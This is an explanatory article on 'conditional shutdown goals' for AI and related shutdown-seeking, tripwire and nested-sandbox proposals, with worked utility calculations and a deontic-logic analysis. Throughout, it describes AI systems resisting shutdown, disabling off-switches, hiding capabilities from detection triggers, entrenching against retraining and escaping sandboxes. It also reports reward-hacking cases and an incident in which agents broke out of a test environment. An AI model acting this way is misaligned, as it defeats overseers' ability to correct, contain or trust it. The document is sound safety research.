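# Conditional shutdown goals: "do not develop a dangerous capability, or shut down"

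## The problem and the origin of the proposal

An AI system with a conditional shutdown goal aims either never to develop a specified dangerous capability or to shut down. A dangerous capability is one that developers want the system not to have, such as the ability to break into computers or escape from the closed environment in which they test it. The goal should give the system no reason to acquire the capability, and a reason to shut down if it develops the capability anyway. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson stated the idea in 2023 in a note to a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a paper mainly about a simpler proposal. There is almost no later discussion of the idea.

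The idea belongs to what Goldstein and Robinson call goal engineering, the search for a goal that even a very capable system could pursue without harming anyone. Much of this work tries to give systems goals that match human ones. People don't share a shutdown goal, conditional or not, because they have no use for an AI system's shutdown as such. The goal is attractive because it is easy to state and easy to reach. Goldstein and Robinson call this strategy "beneficial goal misalignment".

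### Goals, utility and reward

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and a sub-goal is one that it pursues as a means to another goal. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips might adopt the sub-goal of acquiring computing power, and it would drop that sub-goal if more computing power stopped helping it make paperclips. Writers on the subject often say that a system "wants" something or has a "motive". These words are shorthand for what the system's choices tend to bring about, and they imply nothing about feelings.

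To reason about such systems, theorists usually picture an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function U gives every possible outcome o a number, higher for outcomes that serve the final goal better. For each action a open to it, the system multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Real systems do not calculate this sum for everything they do, so arguments that rest on it are about an idealised agent.

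Developers usually give a system its goals by training it. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system acts in an environment and receives numbers assigned by a rule that developers write, called the reward function. Training adjusts the system so that behaviour with high totals becomes more common. The system's final goal is whatever it ends up pursuing after training, which can differ from what the reward function rewards.

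Goldstein and Robinson split the developers' task into two steps, stating the safe goal and then finding a reward function that encodes it. The second step can go wrong. In one case they cite, designers wanted a system to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it for the height of the second block's bottom face. The system flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Another system, being trained to pick up a simulated ball, learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that the people checking its work thought it had grasped the ball.

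Even with a correct reward function, a system can learn a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in other situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For example, training meant to instil the goal of making a thousand paperclips may instead produce a system that makes as many as it can, since both goals can earn the same reward during training.

One of the two authors, replying to a critic under the draft, suggested a way to avoid reward functions. "Language agents", which are programs built around a language model, can take their goal as an English sentence. That makes a goal easy to write down, but the developers still have to find out whether the model will act on the sentence as they meant it.

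### Why so many goals lead to the same sub-goals

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to gain abilities and to stop people from switching it off. Systems with very different final goals will tend to share a few sub-goals, because computing power, resources and continued operation help with nearly everything. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) introduces the problem with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

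An example with invented numbers shows how this follows from the formula. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, so that its expected utility is the probability of delivery. The robot delivers the coffee 95 per cent of the time if nobody switches it off, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves its off-switch alone, the probability of delivery is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it disables the switch first, the probability is 0.95, so it disables the switch even though its utility function places no value on survival.

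The same calculation applies to abilities. If learning to pick locks would let the robot through a locked kitchen door and raise the probability to 0.97, the robot has a reason to learn.

Different numbers can reverse the result. If people were likely to notice the tampering and take the robot apart, leaving the switch alone would score better. The thesis therefore describes a tendency, and philosophers disagree about how strong it is and whether it can support the more alarming forecasts about powerful AI. Choosing a modest goal does not reliably avoid the problem. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a system with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it always has some reason to gather resources and check again.

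The evidence from real systems is mixed, and it is stronger for the pursuit of abilities than for the pursuit of survival. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests. But in the experiments that *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes, the resistance stopped once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. The same clarification also stopped it in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. When the experimenters asked for shutdown only after the task was complete, so that the instructions no longer conflicted, the models always complied. Ambiguous instructions explain these results more simply than a survival drive does, although the experimenters do not rule out such a drive.

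In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said afterwards that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally helpful to the group. Some agents also gave up their own environments to pass data to others, which is not self-preserving behaviour. One incident cannot establish a general tendency, but it illustrates the incentive to acquire abilities that a conditional shutdown goal is supposed to remove.

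### The note of May 2023

Goldstein, then at Australian Catholic University, and Robinson, then at the Australian National University, posted their draft on 31 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. They wrote it during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which presented the fellows' papers as drafts for feedback.

The draft's main proposal is a plain shutdown goal. The system's only final goal is its own shutdown, and its surroundings keep it from shutting down until it has the dangerous capability. The authors call such surroundings an "unfriendly environment". A drawback is that the system has a reason to acquire the capability if that is the way to reach shutdown.

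Zhang (2023) had run into this difficulty twelve days earlier, in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. He named his proposal after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist. A tripwire is a mechanism that reveals or stops a system once it crosses a set threshold, and Zhang's tripwires were problems that would let the system shut itself down as soon as it could solve them. One possible flaw he listed was that such problems might motivate the behaviour he wanted to discourage.

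Goldstein and Robinson's note is nine sentences long and hangs on the end of their own passage about tripwires. They offer it as one more attraction of shutdown goals, a general recipe that guards against any dangerous capability a developer cares to name. The recipe passes through three wordings:

1. "shut down if you develop the dangerous capability"
2. "shut down if you can"
3. "either do not develop the dangerous capability, or shut down"

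The draft treats these as the same goal, but each step between them needs support. The step from the first wording to the second is valid only under the draft's requirement that the system be able to shut down if, and only if, it develops a dangerous capability. Under that requirement, "you have the capability" and "you can shut down" are true in the same cases. Without it, a harmless system might have an ordinary off command within its reach. The first wording would allow that system to carry on working, while the second would require it to stop at once.

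The last step uses a reading of conditionals from logic. Logicians often read "if P, then Q" as "either not P, or Q", which is true whenever P is false. Conditionals in everyday English do not always work that way, but Goldstein and Robinson say that they "interpret" theirs this way. The proposal depends on this choice, because the either-or form allows a system to meet the goal by never developing the capability.

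They draw two consequences from the third wording. A system with this goal "will not necessarily be motivated" to develop the capability, because it already meets its goal without it. If it does develop the capability, it will have a motive to shut down. The first claim is cautious, since "not necessarily" leaves room for a system that acquires the capability for some other reason or by accident.

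The note ends by naming one challenge, designing a reward function with this conditional structure, but does not suggest a solution. For the plain shutdown goal, the draft suggests putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the system a large reward every time it presses the button. That alone would not work for the conditional goal, because it would reward shutdown whatever the system's abilities are and give no reward to a system that stays harmless and keeps working.

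### The published version

*Philosophical Studies* accepted a revised version of the paper in December 2023 and published Goldstein and Robinson's article on 6 June 2024. The article omits the note and the either-or wording without explanation.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) also drops the requirement that the system be able to shut down only if it has the dangerous capability. The system must still be able to shut down if it has the capability, but the paper now allows that developers might also let it shut down without the capability once it has achieved enough of their goals. In that case, "shut down if you can" no longer means the same as "shut down if you develop the capability".

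Unlike the draft, the article directly addresses the concern that shutdown-seeking systems may seem even more motivated than others to develop dangerous capabilities, since they will need those capabilities to shut down. It argues that even if they are more motivated, such systems may still be safer than others, because they will use the capabilities only to shut down. The concern is also doubtful, according to the article, because dangerous capabilities are useful for most goals, so systems with other goals would probably pursue them about as much, or at least not measurably less. The article also advises designers to arrange the environment so that the easiest path to shutdown is to do the work people ask for, and so that a shortcut would require a large leap in ability.

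The second reply is based on the instrumental convergence thesis. If every kind of system has much the same reason to acquire dangerous capabilities, a plain shutdown goal is neither better nor worse than its competitors in this respect. This is a reasonable defence of the plain goal as a comparison, but the incentive remains, and the conditional goal was meant to remove it. The first reply holds only if training has produced a system whose only goal is shutdown.

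### A small literature and its rivals

That note is the only published work on the exact proposal. The long comment thread under the draft is about the plain goal. LessWrong's index page on the wider subject, plex and Dakara's *Tripwire* (2024), lists only ten posts, one of them fiction. Later writers have returned to the plain goal. Conitzer discusses whether and when it would be good to make being turned off an AI system's primary goal. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes the plain goal again as "Meeseeks alignment", a name a commenter had already suggested under the 2023 draft. Most arguments for or against the conditional goal therefore have to come from discussions of related proposals.

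The closest of these is the plain shutdown goal, which Goldstein and Robinson defend in both versions of their paper. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues argued for indifference to shutdown, where the system neither seeks nor avoids being switched off. They feared that a system that seeks shutdown would manipulate people into switching it off. Sceptics object to the whole family of ideas. The writer Gwern, commenting on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, asked what it would mean for a swarm of language-model processes to shut "itself" off when modified copies and newly trained successors may be running alongside the original.

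## How the conditional goal is meant to remove the incentive

A system that lacks the dangerous capability when its developers switch it on already satisfies a conditional shutdown goal. It has no other task, so new abilities cannot bring it any closer to its goal. This argument works well in the environment Goldstein and Robinson had in mind when they wrote their note, but badly where the system can shut down at any time. It also needs revising if the system is given another task.

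The note attaches no numbers to the goal. The utility functions, figures and calculations that follow are illustrations and come from no published source.

### Four outcomes and one failure

Whether the system has met the goal depends on whether it has the capability and whether it has shut down, so there are four possible outcomes. A utility function that fits the either-or wording assigns 1 to the three outcomes that meet the goal and 0 to the fourth, in which the system has the capability and has not shut down.

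| | Still running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the capability | 1 | 1 |
| Has the capability | 0 | 1 |

The only failure is to be capable and still running, so the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = 1 − P(capable and running | a)

If the system acquired the capability on purpose, it would have to shut down to meet its goal, and shutdown might fail, for example because the button is broken. If the probability of failure is f, acquiring the capability has an expected utility of 1 − f, compared with 1 for remaining without it. With f at 10 per cent, the system would be giving up certain success for a 90 per cent chance of success. This capability can only make success less likely, unlike lock-picking, which the coffee-fetching robot had a reason to learn because it made delivery more likely.

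The deterrent is exactly as large as f, so a more reliable off-switch weakens it. If shutdown fails once in a thousand attempts, acquiring the capability lowers the system's expected utility by a thousandth. If shutdown never fails, both options score 1 and the system has no reason to prefer one, so it would act on any other small reason to acquire the capability. Goldstein and Robinson's cautious phrase "will not necessarily be motivated" fits this last case.

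Another attraction of the goal is that the system itself would decide when to shut down. Many safety plans rely on a system letting people switch it off. Conitzer points out that such plans need people who can judge correctly when to do it and who will then act on their judgement, even if the system is bringing them benefits they would rather keep. With a conditional shutdown goal, the developers would still have to choose the capability in advance, but they could do so before they had much to lose.

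### When shutdown is out of reach

In the draft's unfriendly environment, the shutdown button might be in a safe that only a system able to hack could open.

Assume a 1 per cent chance that the capability arises unbidden, as a side effect of training or of work on something else. If that happens, the system gets one attempt at shutdown, which fails 10 per cent of the time. The system has two options:

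- If it stays as it is, it fails only when the capability arises and the shutdown attempt then goes wrong. Its probability of success is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999.
- If it acquires the capability on purpose and then tries to shut down, its probability of success is 0.9.

The system does not deliberately develop the capability. If the capability arises by accident, the system tries to shut down, because an attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time and continuing to run counts as failure. Both consequences that Goldstein and Robinson drew from their third wording hold here.

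In this setting the conditional goal also avoids a problem with the plain shutdown goal. Conitzer worries that a system whose primary goal is to shut down would spend all its time looking for a way to do so, and that companies might reject the design for this reason. He thinks developers could make giving up after a short while the system's best choice. With the conditional goal they would not have to, because the system can reach shutdown only through the capability and is better off without the capability.

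### When shutdown is within reach

Most software can stop itself. Suppose the system has an ordinary off command that it can use at any time, capable or not, and keep the same two probabilities, with each attempt at shutdown failing independently of the others. Waiting has the same probability of success as before, 0.999. But the system can now try to shut down straight away, while it is still harmless. It then fails only if the first attempt goes wrong, the capability later arises, and the second attempt goes wrong as well:

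1 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.9999

Shutting down has the higher expected utility, so an expected utility maximiser tries to shut down as soon as it starts, and tries again if the first attempt fails. The gain is less than a thousandth, but that is enough because the utility function gives no value to running itself.

The result is the same with other numbers. If p is the probability that the capability arises, waiting fails with probability p × f and trying first fails with probability p × f². The second is smaller whenever p is above 0 and f is between 0 and 1. A system could treat the two as equal only if it were certain that the capability would never arise or that shutdown would always work. In discussing other goals, Goldstein and Robinson assume that a capable system always gives some positive probability to anything that might happen. Under that assumption, it is never certain of either.

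If the system can use an off command itself, the conditional goal becomes a plain shutdown goal, which makes the system safe but useless. Developers can avoid this by keeping the off command for themselves, as the draft's requirement implies, but the system would then have a slight incentive to get people to shut it down.

### A duty with a fallback

This result looks odd because the developers wanted a system that stays harmless and meant shutdown as a fallback. Philosophers have long studied duties of this kind in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as one about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. An example is "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise", which applies only if you have broken the duty not to hurt your friend.

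Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to notice, in a four-page paper of 1963, that such duties are hard to express in a formal logic. The encyclopedia explains the difficulty with a promise to help a friend on Friday and an apology on Saturday if you fail to turn up. A dangerous capability fits the same pattern:

1. The system ought not to develop the capability.
2. It ought to be that, if the system does not develop the capability, it does not shut down.
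3. If the system develops the capability, it ought to shut down.
4. The system develops the capability.

In English these sentences are consistent and describe a duty, a fallback and a breach. Logicians translate them into Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook logic of obligation, which has an operator O for "it ought to be that". In this translation, sentences 1 and 2 imply that the system ought not to shut down, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that it ought to shut down. The translation is therefore inconsistent, because an axiom of the logic excludes contradictory obligations.

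One way to remove the contradiction is to put all of sentence 3 inside the operator: "it ought to be that either the system does not develop the capability, or it shuts down". This turns the third wording in Goldstein and Robinson's note into a duty. The encyclopedia points out that this duty already follows from the main duty, sentence 1. In the usual interpretation, something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world. The system never develops the capability in any ideal world, so the either-or statement is true there whatever follows the "or". By the same reasoning, the system ought either not to develop the capability or to copy itself onto every computer on Earth. An either-or duty therefore gives no guidance once the main duty has been violated.

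Goldstein and Robinson's goal is not empty in this way, because it stands alone, without a separate prohibition, and a system that has the capability and is still running has failed at it. But without the prohibition, a system that develops the capability and then shuts down does as well as one that never develops it. The utility function does not mark either option as the fallback, so a cautious system both avoids the capability and shuts down. Deontic logicians have a similar problem, called the pragmatic oddity, in which several of their systems imply that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

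The encyclopedia credits Decew with an objection to one proposed solution of Chisholm's puzzle: a fallback duty should take effect only when the breach is "settled", meaning that nobody can still prevent it. While you can still keep a promise, you ought to keep it and owe no apology. The encyclopedia adds that merely deciding to break a promise should not replace the duty to keep it with a duty to apologise, since that would make duties too easy to escape. The either-or goal allows this escape, because a system that planned from the start to acquire the capability and then shut down would meet the goal in full if shutdown worked.

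The note is also ambiguous about whether "develop" refers to a past event or a present state. If the goal is never to have developed the capability, a breach is final and shutdown is the only option left. If the goal is not to have the capability now, the system could instead get rid of it, perhaps by deleting part of its memory. Developers might welcome that, or they might discover that the system had moved the capability into another program.

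Conditional commands also cause trouble for the either-or reading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, a doctor tells a nurse to change a patient's dressing if the patient is still alive in the morning. The nurse smothers the patient. On the either-or reading, the nurse has carried out the order, because it required only that the patient be dead by morning or have a fresh dressing. A system told to shut down if it develops a dangerous capability could likewise comply by making the condition false. Its developers want the condition to be false, but they may still object to how the system makes it false.

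The same article suggests a more modest reading of conditional desires, on which wanting B if A means preferring A with B to A without B. A desire that the system shut down if it develops the capability then compares only the two outcomes in the bottom row of the table and leaves the value of those in the top row open. Kit Fine's *Compliance and Command III* similarly treats conditional imperatives as plans for particular circumstances, so the plan of taking an umbrella in the rain complies with "take an umbrella if it rains". Such a plan does not settle whether rain is better than sunshine. Goldstein and Robinson's reading gives both outcomes in the top row the highest score, which leads a harmless system to shut itself down.

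Deontic logicians have mostly looked for a way to express "ought, given that". Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, explain that Chisholm's puzzle is important because people took it to show the need for an operator with two places, for what ought to be the case and for the circumstance. Mott, in *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973), describes the lesson of the puzzle as the obvious one that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can get to from here, and not on a perfect world. An expected utility maximiser already works like this, because it chooses the best of the outcomes still open to it. It needs only a utility function with three levels instead of two:

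1. running without the capability
2. shut down
3. running with the capability

A system with this goal prefers first not to develop the dangerous capability, and second to shut down. It keeps running while it lacks the capability. Once the capability arises, shutdown is the best outcome left.

### Why the system also needs a task

Developers also need the first level because the either-or goal alone gives a system no reason to work. A system that sits idle without the capability meets the goal as fully as one that cures diseases. Idleness may even be safer. If working exposes the system to new material and raises its chance of acquiring the capability unintentionally from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, its probability of meeting the goal falls from 0.999 to 0.9989, so it will prefer to do nothing.

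Conitzer's version of the plain shutdown goal includes a second objective for the system to pursue if it fails to shut down. The same arrangement would not work here if the conditional goal had strict priority. A lower-priority task would matter only when two actions were exactly equal in safety, which almost never happens. The system would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in its chance of meeting the conditional goal. The task therefore needs enough weight to outweigh small differences in risk.

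Suppose that running without the capability and doing the task is worth 100, and that shutdown is worth 0. The capability would make the work more productive and add 90, but running with it brings a penalty of 200, so that outcome is worth 100 + 90 − 200 = −10. Keep the 1 per cent chance of an unbidden capability and the 10 per cent chance that shutdown fails, and let the off command be within reach. If the system carries on working, its expected utility is

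0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−10) = 98.99

If the agent tries to shut down at once, it gets a utility of 0 nine times out of ten and is otherwise back where it started, so its expected utility is about 9.9. It therefore chooses to work instead. It also prefers working to acquiring the capability, as long as the penalty is certain. These weights fix the failure of the two-level goal, but they have other drawbacks.

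### Resistance to ordinary shutdown

A system that scores running above shutdown has a reason to avoid shutdown for as long as it is harmless. In the example, switching it off for the weekend lowers its expected utility by 98.99 units. The coffee robot has the same problem. Adding the task makes the system useful but brings back the motive that shutdown goals were supposed to eliminate. Soares and colleagues' work on indifference has the same structure, except that pressing a button, rather than gaining a capability, changes what the system pursues.

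A defender can reply that the system resists only while it lacks the dangerous capability, so people should be able to overrule it. If that capability is hacking, the system cannot hack its off-switch, because developing the ability would require it to shut down. This reply is reasonable if the developers have listed every ability that would make resistance effective. But a system could stall, plead, or arrange for many people to depend on its work without any ability on a list about computer security.

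Developers could also reduce the motive by making shutdown almost as good as working. If shutdown has a utility of 98 instead of 0, carrying on has an expected utility of about 99.87, so an unplanned shutdown lowers the system's expected utility by only 1.87. But the system would then shut down for minor reasons. If a dull assignment had a utility of 97 instead of 100, the system would shut down instead of doing the work.

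### The advantage of not being counted as capable

So far the penalty has been certain, but in practice it may depend on someone noticing the capability. Developers would have to pick a trigger, the event or measurement that counts as having the capability, and a system might have the capability without setting off the trigger. A system that expects to set it off does not acquire the capability, because the penalty of 200 is larger than the gain of 90. If the system instead expects the penalty with a probability of 0.4, the expected penalty is 80, and acquiring the capability gives it an expected net gain of 10.

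The break-even point is 90 ÷ 200, or 45 per cent. The second half of the goal, shutting down if the capability arises anyway, needs a much higher probability. A capable system that escapes the penalty has 190, the value of the work plus the gain, while one that shuts down has 0. Shutdown is the better choice only if the expected penalty is more than 190, which with a penalty of 200 requires a probability above 95 per cent. Between 45 and 95 per cent, the system would not seek the capability, but if it gained the capability by accident, it would stay silent and keep running, so the goal would fail in the case for which the developers added shutdown.

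Larger penalties help with both thresholds:

| Penalty | Chance of penalty needed to deter acquiring the capability | Chance of penalty needed to make a capable system shut down | Value to the system of removing the 1% risk of an unbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | above 45% | above 95% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | above 9% | above 19% | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9% | above 1.9% | 10.81 |

The last column is for the case where the penalty is certain and shutdown is worth 0. Raising the value of shutdown to 98 also helps, lowering the second threshold for a penalty of 200 from 95 to 46 per cent.

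All of this applies to a system that cares about the trigger. A system that cared about the capability itself would gain nothing by fooling a measurement, because it would know it had developed the capability anyway. Developers would prefer the second kind, but training can reward only what they can measure.

### "At once" or "eventually"

The either-or wording sets no deadline for shutting down. A system with the task from the example could acquire the capability, use it to finish the work and collect the full 190, and then shut down. If "shut down" means "shut down eventually", the system has met the conditional goal with no penalty, and its incentive to acquire the capability is as strong as it would be without the goal.

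Conitzer has the same difficulty with the plain goal, and asks for a system that shuts down "gracefully and quickly". A system able to shut itself down might otherwise delay and first make major changes to the world, to make its plan or a backup plan less likely to fail. "Gracefully" excludes methods such as blowing up the world, or releasing other powerful AI systems to check that the shutdown has worked. Conitzer also describes how a language model could miss a shutdown deadline. If earlier training or higher-level instructions required the model always to complete every objective, it might postpone shutdown until it had done its second objective as well as possible. A conditional goal with a task attached also has two parts and carries the same risk.

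Developers could require the system to shut down the instant it gains the capability, but no system can do that. It first has to notice the capability and then carry out the off command, and it keeps running in the meantime. If even a moment of running with the capability counts as permanent failure, the system has already failed by the time it discovers the capability, so a goal this strict gives it no reason to shut down.

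A grace period restores the motive, but the system can use the capability freely until the period ends. A penalty for every hour of delay is more promising. If the penalty were 10 units an hour, though, a system that could get the whole gain of 90 in its first hour would still do so, incur the penalty of 10 and then stop. The hourly penalty has to exceed the most that the system could gain from the capability in any hour. For a fast system with a valuable capability, that amount could be large, and the developers would have to estimate it before they had seen the capability in use.

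### Making sure that the capability never arrives

Goldstein and Robinson call it entrenchment when a system that has already reached its goal keeps acting to make this more certain. They derive entrenchment from three assumptions: the system maximises expected utility, it gives some positive probability to every possible event, and it values only having reached at least its goal, so overshooting does not lower its utility. In the published article, they add a general condition that entrenchment can occur whenever a system can act to raise the probability that it has reached its goal, even after reaching it, without lowering that probability more in some other way.

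They argue that shutdown goals are fairly safe from this. A system that has shut down cannot act, so any entrenchment has to happen before it shuts down. They also argue, borrowing from Descartes, that a system can wrongly believe it has made a thousand paperclips but may be unable to wrongly believe it has ceased to exist.

Neither argument applies to the other half of the conditional goal, which is to avoid developing the dangerous capability. A harmless system that is still running has met the goal so far, but it can always do more to make sure it never develops the capability. It may also have the capability without knowing it, because an ability can go unnoticed until there is an occasion to use it. The system therefore has a reason to test itself repeatedly, avoid reading about computer security, refuse updates that might make it more capable, and, at the extreme, interfere with the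 people who plan to train it further.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a milder example than the murderous nurse. Fred asks his head of department to have him give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended. She agrees, then does everything she can to prevent the extension. On the either-or reading, she has kept her word. A system that blocks every improvement to itself satisfies the conditional goal in the same way.

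How far the system would go depends on the weights. Under the two-level utility function, nothing else has value, so the system would take any step that made an unbidden capability less likely. The three-level ranking sets a limit. With a penalty of 200, removing the whole 1 per cent risk is worth 1.01 units to the system, so it would accept an update that improved its work by 2 units even if refusing would remove the risk. With a penalty of 10,000, removing the risk is worth 10.81 units, and the system would refuse the same update, so a penalty large enough to discourage hiding also makes entrenchment more attractive.

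The goal also limits entrenchment because the most alarming methods usually require dangerous capabilities. To cancel an upgrade by breaking into its developers' computers, a system would first have to learn to hack, and would then have failed at its own goal. This protection covers only the capabilities named in the goal. If that is only hacking, the system could still try to talk its developers out of the upgrade.

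The system may also resist changes to its goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking system may resist losing its shutdown goal, because it would then be less likely to shut down. The same reasoning applies to the conditional goal, since a system without it is more likely to end up running with the dangerous capability. Developers who later decided the capability was harmless and wanted the system to have it might meet the same resistance.

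## A plain shutdown goal, with the capability as the way out

A plain shutdown goal drops the condition, so the system aims only to shut down. If nothing prevents it, the system shuts down as soon as it starts, which is why *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls it fairly safe but not very useful. Supporters of the plain goal therefore rely on an environment that prevents immediate shutdown to get some work out of the system first.

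### Four locked exits

Goldstein and Robinson describe four environments of this kind, one for each of four dangerous capabilities.

| Dangerous capability | What blocks the exit | How a capable system gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The shutdown button is in a safe with cryptographic codes | It cracks the codes and presses the button |
| Using the internet | The shutdown protocol is on a website | It goes online and finds the protocol |
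| Escaping confinement, for a robot | The button is on the far side of a locked door | It gets out of the room and presses the button |
| Disobeying people | Developers have ordered the system not to shut down | It disobeys the order |

In the safe example, the developers also offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks, so a system that can't crack the codes has a reason to do what people ask. Goldstein and Robinson think this bargain would let developers use one goal for every job. Each user could hold a shutdown command and trade it for a different task, whereas a goal about paperclips, even a safe one, wouldn't help someone designing a system to run a business.

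Some of these locks match the capability better than others. For the robot, getting out of the room is exactly what the developers fear, but cracking codes is only one part of hacking. Many break-ins depend on a stolen password or a careless employee. A system that was good at exploiting these but bad at cryptography would stay locked in, despite having an ability its developers had wanted to catch.

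The order not to shut down is the oddest example because it holds only if the system is unable to disobey, whereas people usually think of disobedience as a matter of motive. This system's only motive is to shut down, so it would disobey as soon as it could. It might also persuade people to withdraw the order.

### Zhang's tripwire problems

Zhang proposed nearly the same design in a post of 19 May 2023. His system aims first to cease to exist and only second to finish its task. It can switch itself off by solving a tripwire problem, which should be hard enough that the system ordinarily works on its task, but easy enough that it finds the solution long before it can do anything drastic. Zhang advises developers to err on the side of making the problem too easy, because they can turn the system back on after thinking hard about whether they should.

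He suggests a general puzzle to cap the system's overall ability, and a puzzle slightly outside its assigned subject to catch it when it starts thinking about other things. He would also hide a puzzle where only a system with situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) could see it.

Zhang noticed that his proposed tripwire might motivate the behaviour he wanted to discourage. Hiding the exit helps, because a system cannot work towards an exit it doesn't know about. Zhang thought the problem was less serious for tripwires based on general ability, and harder to avoid for those based on puzzles outside the assigned subject.

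A commenter on the post doubted that a bargain over the task would work. A system that would prefer never to have existed might refuse to cooperate, because developers have no reason to build systems that refuse. Zhang replied that the system could value the task for its own sake and simply value shutdown more. The commenter thought it more sensible to use the goal as a fire alarm, though without much hope that this would work. Developers would train increasingly capable systems that wanted only to shut down, and when one succeeded, they would know to stop there until they could make such systems safe. Zhang agreed that this was better and needed fewer assumptions.

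Another commenter objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wants not to exist, and Zhang added possible suffering to his list of issues. The objection is weaker against a conditional goal that ranks running harmlessly above shutting down, because a system with that goal would ordinarily prefer to keep running.

### Entrenchment and tripwires

A shutdown-seeking system could still entrench itself before it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson consider a system that predicts its first shutdown attempt may fail and that people would then prevent another. Such a system might try to disempower humanity first. They reply that this would be a poor plan because people might fight back and block the shutdown, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. People who noticed the attack could also let the system shut down at once.

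Goldstein and Robinson worry more about temporary shutdown than permanent shutdown, because they think a system seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. A system that expects to run again, especially one with a second goal such as making paperclips, might set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. Some commenters on their draft disagreed. They argued that because people can restart a machine, a system that wanted to stay off for good might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to repair or power it.

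The conditional goal has the same difficulty once the capability has arisen, because a restart would leave the system capable and running. The plain goal does better on entrenchment, because the conditional goal gives even a harmless system reasons to entrench itself to make sure it stays harmless.

Goldstein and Robinson call the tripwire perhaps the biggest advantage of their proposal. Developers who release a system have to keep checking whether it has gained abilities such as hacking. If the system shuts down when it gains one, they can monitor for these abilities indirectly, without devoting resources to the task. Goldstein and Robinson concede that this does not help with a dangerous system that imitates a safe one during testing, or with a system that loses its shutdown goal.

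A conditional goal could also work as a tripwire, but the system's continued running would give developers less information. A system with a plain shutdown goal is always trying to shut itself down, so if it is still running, it probably can't. A system with a conditional goal may be running because it is harmless, because it hasn't noticed the capability, or because it expects to escape the penalty for having it. The plain goal gives clearer evidence because the system keeps trying to shut down, but that is also the goal's main drawback.

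### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer presented the most detailed version of the design at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He compares it to a safety valve, which opens when pressure reaches a certain level.

Conitzer considers two ways to get work out of the system. Developers can make shutdown its only goal and promise to switch it off after it does a reasonable job, as in the example of the safe. The system then works in order to be switched off, so it has to expect people to keep their promise. Alternatively, developers can make shutdown its primary objective and helpfulness a secondary one, to pursue if it fails to shut down. Work then brings it no closer to shutdown, and it turns to work when it has run out of promising ways to escape.

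The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The system communicates with people through a restricted channel, perhaps text messages only. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that breaking out takes just enough ability to start worrying the developers. A simple, fast and reliable off-switch sits between the two sandboxes. The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to break as the developers can make it, and they tell the system that breaking out of it is not the preferred way to shut down.

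Conitzer proposes that any worrying ability should give the system a quick way out of the inner sandbox. To detect unrestricted internet access, he would set up a public website and tell the system about it. A single visit would release the system from the inner sandbox or shut it down immediately. To detect skill at manipulating people, he suggests puzzles about what other people think and want. Solving these puzzles would also open the sandbox. They should be easier than manipulating the system's users.

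A system that aims only to press its shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one that aims only to shut down might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the system aims to shut itself down by pressing the button.

### The theorem and its four-part assumption

Conitzer sketches a proof that such a design could prevent dangerous AI, given strong assumptions. He describes each system by a capabilities vector, a list of numbers for its level in each ability. His assumption is that for every dangerous vector c there is a vector a, lower in every ability, such that:

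- (a) a system at a, or at any level above it, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try a system with a vector b between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
- (c) the system at b will choose to break out immediately and press the button; and
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

The theorem is that developers who meet this assumption never create a system with a dangerous capabilities vector.

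The proof is by contradiction. Suppose, as an invented example, that systems are scored from 0 to 10 on hacking and persuasion, and that developers create a dangerous one at (8, 6). By part (a), systems can already break out once they reach some lower level, say (5, 3). By part (b), the developers had earlier tried a system in between, say at (6, 4). It could break out, and by part (c) it did so and pressed the button. By part (d), the developers then stopped, so they never created the system at (8, 6), which contradicts the supposition. The system at (6, 4) can't have been dangerous either, or the same argument would have stopped the developers before they reached it.

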